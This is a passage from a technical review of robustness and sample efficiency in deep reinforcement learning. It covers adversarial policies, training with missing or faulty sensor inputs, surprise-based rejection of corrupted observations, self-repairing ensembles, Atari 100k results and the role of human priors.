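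The pixel mask did less well. It beat the unmasked network on unseen levels in four games and scored lower in six, often by small margins. Maps of the network's attention in one *Dodgeball* example suggest a possible reason, though they can't confirm it. On a training level, the pixel-masked agent focused on its surroundings but also used some features of the layout. On an unseen level, it also used parts of the picture with no obvious meaning, while the sparse agent kept to the area it was facing. The comparison is also not entirely fair to pixel masks, because Horsch and colleagues describe no similar target for how much the pixel mask should hide, and *MaDi* was designed to remove distractions, not to cope with new level layouts.

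The sparse policy clearly plays better on unseen levels, but the experiment gives only limited evidence that this is because it stopped overfitting to unnecessary inputs. In *Dodgeball*, it scored about 2.5 times as much as the unmasked policy on the levels it had trained on and about 2.8 times as much on unseen levels, so most of the improvement came from playing better on all levels. The generalisation gap grew from 1.48 to 2.29 in *Dodgeball* and from 0.90 to 4.36 in *Maze*. All the methods also used the same training settings, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning these for each game might narrow the differences.

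A sparse policy doesn't necessarily use the right inputs. Horsch and colleagues illustrate their idea with a CoinRun level in which the agent needs to see its surroundings and the coin. But a policy that ignores the coin and runs right would complete just as many ordinary levels with fewer paths, so the penalty on paths could make such a policy more likely. The sparse policy scored 8.84 out of 10 on unseen CoinRun levels, but the coin was in its usual place in those levels, so the score doesn't show whether the agent was using it.

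### When hiding the opponent helps

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes a case in which hiding a useful input protected an agent. In the simulated game *You Shall Not Pass*, one humanoid figure tries to run past another. The researchers trained an adversary to exploit a fixed agent, which lost to it 86% of the time.

They then tested the same agent with its observation of the opponent's position fixed at a value typical of the start of a game. The masked agent won 99% of games against the adversary. Hiding the adversary's position would hardly have helped if the adversary had been winning by physically blocking the agent, so it had been winning by changing what the agent observed.

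The mask made the agent worse in ordinary play. A normal opponent won 47% of games against the unmasked agent and 78% against the masked one. An agent that can't see its opponent will run into it more often. Some of the decline may have occurred because the researchers froze the input without retraining the agent, which had never learned to play without it.

The opponent's position was a useful input, because the agent did worse in ordinary play without it. Removing it also made the agent harder to exploit, but that doesn't by itself show that the agent had used too many inputs. In *Pong*, by contrast, SCoBots did no worse when they trained without the opponent's position.

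The agent in *You Shall Not Pass* had the right input but reacted badly to values that normal opponents seldom produce. The first explanation fits this best. Training against more varied opponents might have taught the agent to handle unusual movements. Penalizing the number of inputs it used would have discouraged it from watching its opponent at all.

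## Does practice with missing inputs make agents robust?

Most deep RL agents receive every input at every training step, so training gives them no incentive to learn to act without one. The agent in *You Shall Not Pass*, for example, had always seen its opponent's position until researchers hid it. If this is why agents fail when an input is missing, hiding inputs during training should prevent the failure.

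The evidence suggests that training with missing inputs teaches agents to cope with the kinds of gap they practise on, but protects them much less against a sensor that reports a wrong value.

### What reaches the network when a sensor fails

When a sensor fails, an ordinary network may receive a zero, the last value the sensor reported, a fixed value or random noise.

Replacing a missing input with zero is risky because zero can also be a real reading, as in the cart-pole task. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), the controller receives the length of the queue in each lane, so a failed sensor that outputs zero makes the lane look empty. The controller could then keep the light red for a long line of cars.

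The last reported value is a reasonable guess if the quantity changes slowly. For the ball in *Pong*, it is soon wrong.

Designers can also tell the network that a value is missing. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) reviews agents that can skip observations. Some receive zeros or an empty observation, and some estimate the missing state. Others receive the last measured value with a flag that shows whether it is fresh. With a flag, the network can learn to distinguish a real zero from a missing reading.

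*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) compares two ways of controlling simulated robots: soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm for continuous control, and simple oscillators that move the joints rhythmically without reading any sensors. The study tests them with noisy sensors and with failed sensors that output only zeros or only fives, a large value for these tasks. SAC did better on most tasks when the sensors worked, but its performance fell rapidly when they failed or became noisy. Sensor faults can't affect the oscillators, but the oscillators also can't respond to changes in the robot's movement or surroundings.

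### Practice changes what a policy depends on

The most direct test is to train the same kind of agent with and without missing inputs. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) does this with a simulated four-legged robot, hiding 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the sensor data in each of two training stages. The model trained with no data hidden performed very well on complete data but badly when data were missing. The amount of hidden data mattered more in the second stage, when the model was controlling the robot itself. This suggests that agents benefit most from practice in which they act on incomplete data and experience the results.

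The traffic controller also became fairly robust when it trained with failing sensors. The failures included random bursts and a sensor that read zero for two hours.

A newer study, *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026), shows that losing even a little input can harm a policy trained only on complete data. It examines robot-arm policies that learn from demonstrations and use a colour camera and a depth camera. The depth camera measures distances but leaves holes in the image where it gets no reading. The policies were trained on complete depth images, then tested on images with holes. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for three networks that process the depth image.

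| Share of depth image missing | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −3.6 | −6.4 | −10.1 |
| 2.0% | −10.9 | −17.1 | −28.4 |
| 64.3% | −16.8 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

When the depth image had as many holes as a real camera produces, the MoGe-2 policy's success rate was 27.1 points lower than that of a policy trained without a depth camera. The DINOv2 policy was 14.2 points worse, while the difference for ResNet-18 was small enough to be chance. The networks that extracted the most information from depth lost the most when it was incomplete. The remaining depth data still helped somewhat, since every policy did at least 10 points worse when the depth image was blank.

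Conversely, policies trained with holes did no better when the researchers removed the holes. A policy seems to learn how much to rely on an input during training, and this reliance changes little afterwards.

Training on complete observations encourages agents to depend on them. But agents can avoid this dependence without practicing on missing observations. The compressed policies that Eysenbach and colleagues tested coped with dropped observations, even though none were dropped during training.

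### Observational dropout

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, went further and hid the whole observation at most time steps. In their method, observational dropout, the agent receives the real observation with probability $p$. At other times an internal model $M$ generates a substitute from the previous observation and action:

$$\hat o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(\hat o_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

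The policy acts on $\hat o$ with no indication of whether it is a real observation or the model's output. During a long gap between observations, the model works from its own earlier output, so its errors can build up until the next real observation corrects them. The policy and the model learn together from the task reward alone, with no separate objective for accurate prediction.

Freeman and colleagues first tested the method on the cart-pole swing-up task. The agent could still solve it when it saw 10% of frames, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw 5%. These rates leave long gaps between observations. The chance that the next 20 frames are all missing is 12% when the agent sees 10% of frames and 36% when it sees 5%.

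To see what the models had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside them, then tested those policies on the real task. Policies trained in models from agents that saw about 3% to 5% of frames could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Agents that saw more frames never learned a useful model, because they could do the task without one. Mild dropout may therefore do little to prepare an agent for a long gap in its observations.

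The models also learned only what the reward required. In one of them, the pole balanced at a slight tilt. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a typical model could predict how the view would shift when the agent moved down or right, but not up or left. In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of frames missing. Its model could predict bends in the road, though after a long gap between frames it sometimes predicted one that wasn't there.

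*Lights out* (2023) trained agents to get through parts of a maze while temporarily blind, and varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Agents needed training that looked three steps ahead for one pattern of blackout, four for another and nine for a zigzag. While blind, the agents sometimes got stuck repeating their last action.

Freeman and colleagues showed that agents can learn to work with very few observations. But each agent was tested at the same rate of gaps it had trained with, and every real observation was accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would cope with a failure it had not practised.

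### Agents that pay to look

Bellinger and several co-authors let the agent decide when to go without an observation. They had in mind fields such as chemistry and medicine, where a measurement can be slow or expensive. At each step the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and whether to measure the result, $m_t$. Each measurement has a price $C$, so the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - C(m_t)\big)\Big]$$

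*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) begins with small tasks that need no neural network. Its agent lost some reward each time it measured the state. It learned from its measurements how each action changes the state, and gradually replaced measurements with its own estimates. On *Frozen Lake*, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, a standard agent took 14.0 steps on average and measured at every one. The agent that could skip measurements made only 10.5 but took 18.5 steps. On a taxi task, it made 12.1 measurements in 15.3 steps, while the standard agent made 14.8 measurements in 14.8 steps.

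Relying on the estimates too early can cancel out the saving. An agent that is wrong about its state tends to choose the wrong action, and it assigns what it learns to the wrong state. In a task where actions sometimes had the opposite effect, an agent that switched to estimates too soon needed more steps and measurements.

Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to deep RL. When the agent skipped a measurement, it received the last measured value and a flag that marked it as old. In Cartpole, a simpler task in which the pole starts upright, the agent earns one point for each of up to 200 steps. The agent measured at every step when there was no penalty for measuring. With a penalty of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points per measurement, it measured at every other step and scored about 190, 180 and 170.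 These scores are about 200 points minus the penalty for 100 measurements, so the agent kept the pole up with half the observations.

This supports the second explanation. The agent could manage with half of its observations, but it requested all of them until it was penalized for requesting them.

The agent couldn't skip two measurements in a row because it had no memory. It would see the same outdated value and the same flag after one step without a measurement as after five, so it couldn't tell how old the value was. Agents with recurrent networks skipped more than half of their measurements.

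In 2023, Bellinger and colleagues compared the flag method with an agent that chooses an action, repeats it up to three times and then measures. The table gives the share of steps without a measurement, calculated from the ratios they report. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft.

| Task | Agent that repeats actions | Agent with old value and flag |
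|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 56% | 27% |
| Acrobot | 31% | 51% |
| Lunar Lander | 61% | 25% |

Skipping more measurements was not always better. On Acrobot, the agent with the flag sometimes stopped measuring near the end and took much longer to reach its goal. In *Pong*, both agents sensibly measured less often when the ball was moving away from their paddle. But when the agent with the flag expected to win a rally, it stopped measuring until the rally ended, and it usually lost if it had been wrong.

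Agents can therefore do without a quarter to well over half of their measurements on simple tasks. But these agents choose which measurements to skip, and they learn to skip them when doing so does little harm. A failing sensor may go blank when the agent most needs it, such as just as the ball reaches the paddle.

### Keeping a belief about what is missing

A missing reading can often be estimated from the others. If a robot's knee sensor drops out, for example, the readings from its other joints and its last command still indicate roughly where the knee is. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, built BI-PPO (belief imputation PPO), which estimates missing readings in this way.

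The agent maintains a belief about the state, in the form of a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The covariance describes how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors in different quantities go together. At each step, a learned model uses the previous belief and action to predict a new mean $\tilde\mu_t$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma_t$. The readings $x_t$ that do arrive then correct the prediction:

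$$\mu_t = \tilde\mu_t + F_t(x_t - \tilde\mu_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = \tilde\Sigma_t - F_t\tilde\Sigma_t$$

The matrix $F_t$ controls the size of the correction. It gives a reading more influence when the prediction is uncertain and less when the sensor is noisy. A missing reading has no influence, and the method marks it with a special symbol to distinguish it from a reading of zero.

Suppose the model predicts a position of 2.0 and a speed of 1.0, each with a variance of 1, and with a covariance of 0.5. The position sensor fails, but an accurate speed sensor reads 1.4. The speed is 0.4 higher than predicted, so the agent raises its position estimate by half that amount, to 2.2. The variance of the position falls from 1 to 0.75, although no position reading arrived. The policy receives both the mean and the covariance, so it can learn to act more cautiously when the estimate is uncertain.

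Wang and colleagues tested BI-PPO on eight simulated control tasks with up to 30% of readings missing. Agents that filled each gap with the last available value did poorly as more readings went missing. Agents with recurrent networks did better, but BI-PPO did best overall, even though the recurrent agents had trained for ten times as many steps.

The method assumes that a sensor's chance of dropping out doesn't depend on the value it would have reported. A sensor that cuts out whenever its joint moves too fast would break that assumption, because a missing reading would be evidence of high speed. BI-PPO also requires the missing readings to be identified. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the harder case in which a sensor suddenly reports something completely different.

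### When a reading is wrong instead of absent

A misaligned sensor keeps sending normal-looking numbers, and nothing flags them as wrong. Training with wrong values can help if they come from the same sensor that later fails. The locomotion study also trained a SAC agent with random noise on one sensor that carried no useful information. That agent learned to disregard the sensor, while an ordinary SAC agent remained highly sensitive to it. This result also fits the second explanation, because the noise gave the agent a reason to ignore a sensor it had never needed.

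Network design can also help. *AnyMorph* (2022) replaces a growing share of a simulated robot's sensor readings with random noise and measures the loss in reward. Its attention-based policy was more robust overall than earlier designs on all eight tasks.

But practice with one kind of fault transfers poorly to others. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. One had trained with Gaussian noise added to its images. It coped with moderate Gaussian noise in testing but got noticeably worse as failures increased. Another had trained with whole sensors randomly hidden, which taught it to drive without them but not to recognise when one was unreliable. It was still vulnerable to glare, which turns an image white, and to lag, which repeats old frames.

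Zollicoffer and colleagues found clearer evidence for this when they compared two ways to detect bad frames so that the agent could reject them. One was an image classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise. The other needed no examples of faults and instead used the agent's surprise. The table shows average driving scores when 75% of frames were corrupted.

| How the agent detects bad frames | Gaussian noise | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
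|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier did better on the fault it had trained on and on blocked views, but failed badly on the other three. The surprise detector never did very well, but its average score stayed positive. Scores varied widely between runs, by more than 600 points for the classifier under glare, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

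### Rejecting inputs that surprise the agent

Zollicoffer and colleagues build their method on a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next. From its history $h_t$, the model predicts an internal description of the situation, $z_t$. It revises this description when the observation $x_t$ arrives. Surprise is the size of the revision, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

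$$\text{surprise} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

If the observation matches the prediction, the surprise is close to zero. In tests, it increased with the amount of noise.

An agent with several sensors first calculates the surprise from each one separately. It then switches sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. The world model trains with randomly hidden sensors (dropout), which prepares the agent to work without a sensor and keeps a switched-off sensor from being surprising in itself.

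In CARLA, the researchers corrupted up to five sensors without telling the agent which ones. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that rejected surprising sensors usually lost much less. That agent still did worse as lag increased. An old frame may be hard to detect because it shows the road as it was moments earlier.

At least one sensor always worked in these tests. For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues used a different version. It rejects any frame that the model reconstructs unusually badly and uses the model's prediction instead. On a four-lane road, this version outscored the alternatives for every kind of corruption they tested. Corrupting more frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely, which would make sense if prediction errors accumulate over long gaps.

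An agent can't tell a faulty sensor from an unusual event by how surprising an observation is. A child running into the road is also surprising, and an agent that rejected that observation would ignore the one it most needed. If several sensors showed the child, their agreement might help, but the CARLA tests concern corrupted images and don't show whether it would.

### Repairing the policy while it runs

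The methods described so far leave the policy unchanged after training. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) let the policy keep learning after a sensor fails, without guidance from a human or a reward.

Their controller is an ensemble of recurrent networks that choose each action together. Each network receives a different random selection of the sensor readings, so a fault in one reading should directly affect only the networks that receive it. The networks learned from 50 recorded runs to imitate an expert policy trained with PPO.

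Each network $n$ proposes an action $\mu_n$ and gives a variance $\sigma_n^2$ that expresses its uncertainty. The controller adds the proposals to a running estimate $\bar\mu$ one at a time:

$$k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2 + \sigma_n^2}, \qquad \bar\mu_n = \bar\mu_{n-1} + k_n(\mu_n - \bar\mu_{n-1})$$

If the running estimate is 1 with a variance of 1, and the next network outputs 0 with a variance of 9, then $k_n = 0.1$ and the estimate moves only to 0.9. The robot takes the final estimate as its action. This estimate is also the training target for every network, and the least certain networks are trained most strongly towards it. The networks update after every step.

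Lemmel and colleagues tested this on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They added 0.1 to one reading, the angle between the body and the front left leg. That is about 6 degrees if the simulator measures angles in radians, as is usual. The offset stopped all three ensembles they tested from walking, whether the networks saw each reading with a probability of 100%, 70% or 50%.

None of the ensembles recovered with learning switched off. With learning on, the 70% and 50% ensembles returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes, but the 100% ensemble did not. Recovery therefore required both masking and continued learning.

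Masking did surprisingly little on its own. In a group of ten networks that each receive half the readings, about five would not receive the faulty one and should still choose sensible actions. The method relies on the other networks' uncertainty estimates being high, so that their actions get less weight. But a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, as the DQN in *Amidar* was when it overestimated how well it would do on altered boards. This may have happened here, though the experiment doesn't test it.

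Results were more modest for two other faults. When the researchers fixed a joint angle in the left back leg at zero, a 50% ensemble recovered only partly. When they gradually added noise to two readings of a running cheetah, the ensemble travelled further with learning on than off, but eventually collapsed.

The Ant results for the offset come from three runs per ensemble. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested several different faults at once, faults that depend on the robot's own movements, or a physical robot. A real robot might also damage itself before it recovered.

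### What each method covers and what it costs

These methods solve different parts of the problem, as the table shows.

| Method | Missing readings | Wrong readings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout in training | Works for gaps like those in training | Limited protection, especially against glare and lag | Designers have to choose what to hide |
| Memory | Recurrent agents skipped over half their measurements and beat filling with the last value | Little direct evidence | Recurrent agents needed more training in the tests by Wang and colleagues |
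| Prediction | Covers long gaps, or up to 30% of readings missing at random | Needs a way to identify them | Errors build up during a gap |
| Prediction with rejection | Can switch off a blank sensor | Works for several image faults, less well for lag | May reject genuine but unusual events |
| Learning during operation | Partial recovery from a reading fixed at zero | Near-full recovery from a small offset | The robot may fail while it learns |

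Combining methods makes sense, and Zollicoffer and colleagues combine dropout with prediction and rejection. A robot could use prediction to get through a brief gap in its observations and learn during operation to adjust to a permanent offset. None of these studies tests such a combination against a full range of faults.

Random dropout can also slow learning at first, because the agent has less information. Zollicoffer and colleagues saw this on six tasks, but the agents trained with dropout eventually matched or slightly exceeded those trained without it, and their scores varied less. In the earlier *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), agents instead learned much faster when training randomly hid whole sensors, but finished with slightly lower scores. Agents trained without this dropout did badly when a sensor failed. The two studies used different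 algorithms and tasks, so neither pattern is a general rule.

Prediction adds computation. BI-PPO averaged 5.1 seconds per episode, compared with 2.7 for the simpler and recurrent alternatives, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of readings. Its effect on learning speed varied between tasks, even when no readings were missing. On the running cheetah, BI-PPO reached a score of 4,156 within two million steps, while ordinary PPO reached 1,549. On a walking task, it needed 489,000 steps to reach a set score that PPO reached in 252,000.

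Some missing readings may be impossible to make up for. Every method that Wang and colleagues tested did badly at balancing two linked poles on a cart when many readings were missing. They suspect that each reading in that task contains critical information, so losing one would leave the agent with too little to work from.

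## Do slow learning and fragility have the same cause?

The evidence suggests that slow learning and fragility partly share a cause. An agent that doesn't know which inputs matter needs experience to find out, and anything it fails to learn may hurt its performance later, when those inputs change. This might explain why methods that help an agent cope with missing readings, such as BI-PPO, can also change how fast it learns. But agents also learn slowly for reasons unrelated to their inputs, and many remain fragile after far more training than they need.

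### From 39 days to two hours

Atari agents are commonly trained on 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play. The people in the HackAtari tests practised for 10 to 15 minutes, so an agent trained this way gets between 3,700 and 5,600 times as much practice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) reports that the original DQN never reached human level on the median Atari game, even after 200 million frames. A later version needed 70 million, and Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, needed 18 million, or about 83 hours of play. Some researchers still train for 200 million frames per game, as in the main experiments of *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

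Researchers who study learning speed use a benchmark called Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, per game (*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, 2026). The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, 2026).

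A few easy games can inflate the mean human-normalised score, so researchers also report the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

Among the older methods, *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean of 0.54 for an enhanced version of Rainbow and 0.65 for SPR, a 2020 method that also trains the network to predict its own future internal descriptions of the game. In the table of later results, the figures for BBF, which uses a much larger network and trains on each piece of experience many times, come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. The other figures come from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ITC. Every method in the table except BBF learns a model of the game and lets the agent practise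 inside it.

| Method | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| STORM (2023) | 1.22 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Simulus (2025) | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ITC (2026) | 1.62 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

ITC has the highest IQM in the table, and BBF has the highest mean. ITC's median score is close to human level after 400,000 frames. Rainbow needed 45 times as many frames for its median to reach human level, but it was tested on a larger and harder set of games.

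An agent with an average near 1 can still play some games worse than a person. ITC beat the human reference in 13 of the 26 games. It scored 91.9 in *Boxing*, where the reference is 12.1, but only 1,274 in *Seaquest*, where the reference is 42,055. The reference players were professionals, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). They averaged 14.6 in *Pong*, while the people in the HackAtari tests averaged −13.7.

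Sample efficiency on Atari has improved greatly. But agents are scored on the same unchanged games they trained on, so we can't tell from the scores whether faster learners are less fragile. Some tests also leave out "sticky actions", which make a game less predictable by randomly repeating the agent's last action. Without them, an agent can benefit more from memorising a route.

### Learning to ignore noise

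Irrelevant inputs may both slow learning and make an agent fragile. Ng's theorem shows that they can increase the amount of data a learner needs, and in the four-input example, the weights left on them later caused errors. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023) measured their effect on learning speed by adding random numbers as extra inputs alongside the sensor readings of four simulated bodies.

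If a body has $d$ real readings and a fraction $n$ of the agent's inputs is noise, the agent receives $d/(1-n)$ inputs in total, with no indication of which are real. For the Humanoid, a two-legged figure with 376 real readings, that means 3,760 inputs when 90% are noise and 37,600 when 99% are.

The method, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), starts with a random 20% of the possible connections between the inputs and the network's first layer. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest 5% of these connections and adds the same number in random places. Connections to useful readings tend to grow stronger and survive, while those to noise inputs tend to stay weak and be removed. Over training, connections shifted from the noise inputs to the useful readings.

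Grooten and colleagues combined ANF with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and trained each agent for a million steps. With 90% noise on the Humanoid, ordinary TD3 had a return of 817 and the ANF version had 4,968, about what ordinary agents scored without noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running cheetah, ordinary TD3 had 9,453 and the ANF version had 11,086. The gap may be smaller there because the cheetah has only 17 real readings, so 90% noise adds 153 inputs, compared with 3,384 on the Humanoid.

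Having fewer connections explains part of the gain. A network with fixed sparse connections also beat ordinary TD3 on the noisy Humanoid, but did significantly worse than ANF. An agent can therefore learn slowly because it has trouble ignoring irrelevant inputs, and changing the network can fix much of that.

Grooten and colleagues also shuffled all the inputs, 95% of which were noise, every million steps. Performance dropped considerably after each shuffle, even for the ANF agents, which had learned to ignore noise. The ANF agents did recover faster than the others.

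But shuffling also moves the useful readings, so it would disrupt any network that has a fixed position for each input. If slow learning and fragility have the same cause, an ANF agent should lose less performance than an ordinary one when only the noise changes. Grooten and colleagues made the noise up to 16 times louder, and ANF agents performed much better than ordinary ones, but the agents trained with the louder noise from the start.

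These noise inputs also differ from the ones that usually make agents fragile. The noise changes at every step, so an agent gets plenty of evidence that it doesn't matter. The cars' colours in *Freeway* never change during training. Constant inputs like these shouldn't slow learning much, because they add no random variation, but they give the agent no evidence that they are irrelevant. So the same inability to tell which inputs matter could cause slow learning in one environment and fragility in another.

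### Five objects in any order

An agent can also waste experience by treating equivalent situations as different. Suppose it has to reach the nearest of five identical pieces of food. An ordinary network receives their positions in a fixed order, so swapping two pieces gives it a new input even though the best action is the same. The network has to learn from experience that the order doesn't matter.

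Mern, Sadigh and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Exchangeable Input Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many duplicates this creates. If each of $m$ objects takes a different one of $n$ possible values, the number of ordered inputs and the number of unordered ones are

$$|S| = \frac{n!}{(n-m)!}, \qquad |\hat S| = \frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}$$

If $m$ objects must occupy different positions, there are $m!$ times as many ordered arrangements as unordered ones. With five objects and 100 possible positions, there are about 9.03 billion ordered arrangements and 75.3 million unordered ones, a ratio of $5! = 120$. If objects can share a position, the ratio falls to about 109.

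To remove the duplicates, Mern and colleagues apply the same small network to each object, multiply each result by a learned importance weight and add the products. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the policy receives the same input however the objects are listed. Objects of different kinds, such as food and poison, get separate sums.

An agent trained using PPO with ordered inputs failed to solve the food task within 1,000 rounds of training when there were more than two pieces of food. With the order-invariant design, it solved the task with up to five. It also handled five pieces of food and five of poison, while the ordered version again failed with more than two of each. In a harder task, a vehicle had to protect a convoy from attackers. The ordered version learned nothing in 20 million steps, while the order-invariant version came close to the best possible policy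 in 6 million.

The factor of $m!$ can't account for all of this. With three pieces of food it is only 6, yet the ordered version already failed. The importance weights may have helped too, by letting the policy concentrate on the nearest piece. A network can also apply what it learns in one arrangement to similar ones, so reducing the number of inputs by a factor of 120 doesn't necessarily reduce the experience needed by the same factor.

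Still, order-invariant designs give some of the clearest support for a common cause, because one property can both reduce the experience an agent needs and prevent a failure. A policy that ignores the order of its inputs can't fail because that order changes. Tang and Ha's order-invariant cart-pole network, for example, kept working when its inputs were reordered. But this protects only against changes of order, and moving the food to places the agent has never seen could still make the agent fail.

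### What people know before they play

People seldom have to learn from scratch which parts of a screen matter. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this prior knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance but not its structure.

Forty people played a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. They finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 key presses. An RL agent designed for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million actions for each version. It had no prior knowledge of ladders or princesses, so changing how they looked didn't slow it down.

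The main experiment used a larger game, in which players had to fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
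| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is helped people less than the general assumptions that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of the visual cues, people took 20 minutes, 11 times as long as with them, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others quit, so the 20-minute figure may understate how hard it was.

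These results are consistent with slow learning and fragility having a common cause. A person who assumes that a ladder is for climbing doesn't need thousands of attempts to learn it, and doesn't have to learn it again when the ladder changes colour. The same knowledge could make people both fast learners and robust to such changes, and an agent without it would be slow to learn and fragile.

Visual knowledge explains only part of the difference in speed, though. In the simple game, the new textures roughly doubled the number of actions people needed, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many as they did. People could still use their knowledge of gravity and arrow keys, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Dubey and colleagues trained the agent separately on each version, so its equal speed on both doesn't mean that a policy trained on one would work on the other.

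Prior knowledge can also make a player more fragile. People took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks because they relied on assumptions that save time in most games but were wrong in this one. An agent with strong built-in assumptions might learn faster but fail in a similar way when those assumptions are wrong.

Researchers have built some of these assumptions into agents. ITC is based on the assumption that most of what appears in one frame was already in the last, so its model can predict the next frame by copying pieces of the previous one instead of generating them all again. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, adding this copying step to an existing method raised the return from 54% to 63% of the maximum after 500,000 steps, and from 69% to 72% after a million. The gain was larger early in training, as expected if the assumption reduces the experience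 an agent needs.

Hlynsson (2021), in *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning*, tried to get a similar benefit without supplying knowledge by hand. He developed three ways to learn a simpler description of the environment before or alongside the policy. He concluded that such descriptions can speed up learning, although each method had weaknesses. Neither his conclusion nor the Craftax result shows that the agents coped better with changed observations.

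### Slow learning with nothing to ignore

Irrelevant inputs don't seem to be the main reason for slow learning, because agents learn slowly even with few of them. Irpan's examples include simulated robots that receive little more than the positions and speeds of their own joints, yet still need between 100,000 and 10 million steps, depending on the task. A planner with access to the physics simulator can control similar bodies without training. The learning agents have to discover how their actions affect the body by trial and error.

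Exploration can also go wrong when every input is useful. Irpan describes a HalfCheetah agent that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses that it first discovered falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then built on that habit until learning to run properly would have meant earning less reward for a while. The agent had all the readings it needed, but its behaviour no longer produced the experience that would have taught it to run.

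Another cause is how agents reuse their data. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step in the environment. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and BBF does best at a ratio of 8. More updates let the agent learn more from each step, but they also train it repeatedly on its first experiences, which come from nearly random play. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described the resulting problem, which they called primacy bias, where the network fits its early data so closely that it struggles to learn from better data later.

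Primacy bias is one form of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. Sokar and colleagues found in 2023 that many of a network's units can become inactive during training. A common remedy, which BBF relies on, is to reset some of the weights periodically. The agent's experience stays in its replay memory, so the reset weights can be trained on early and late data together.

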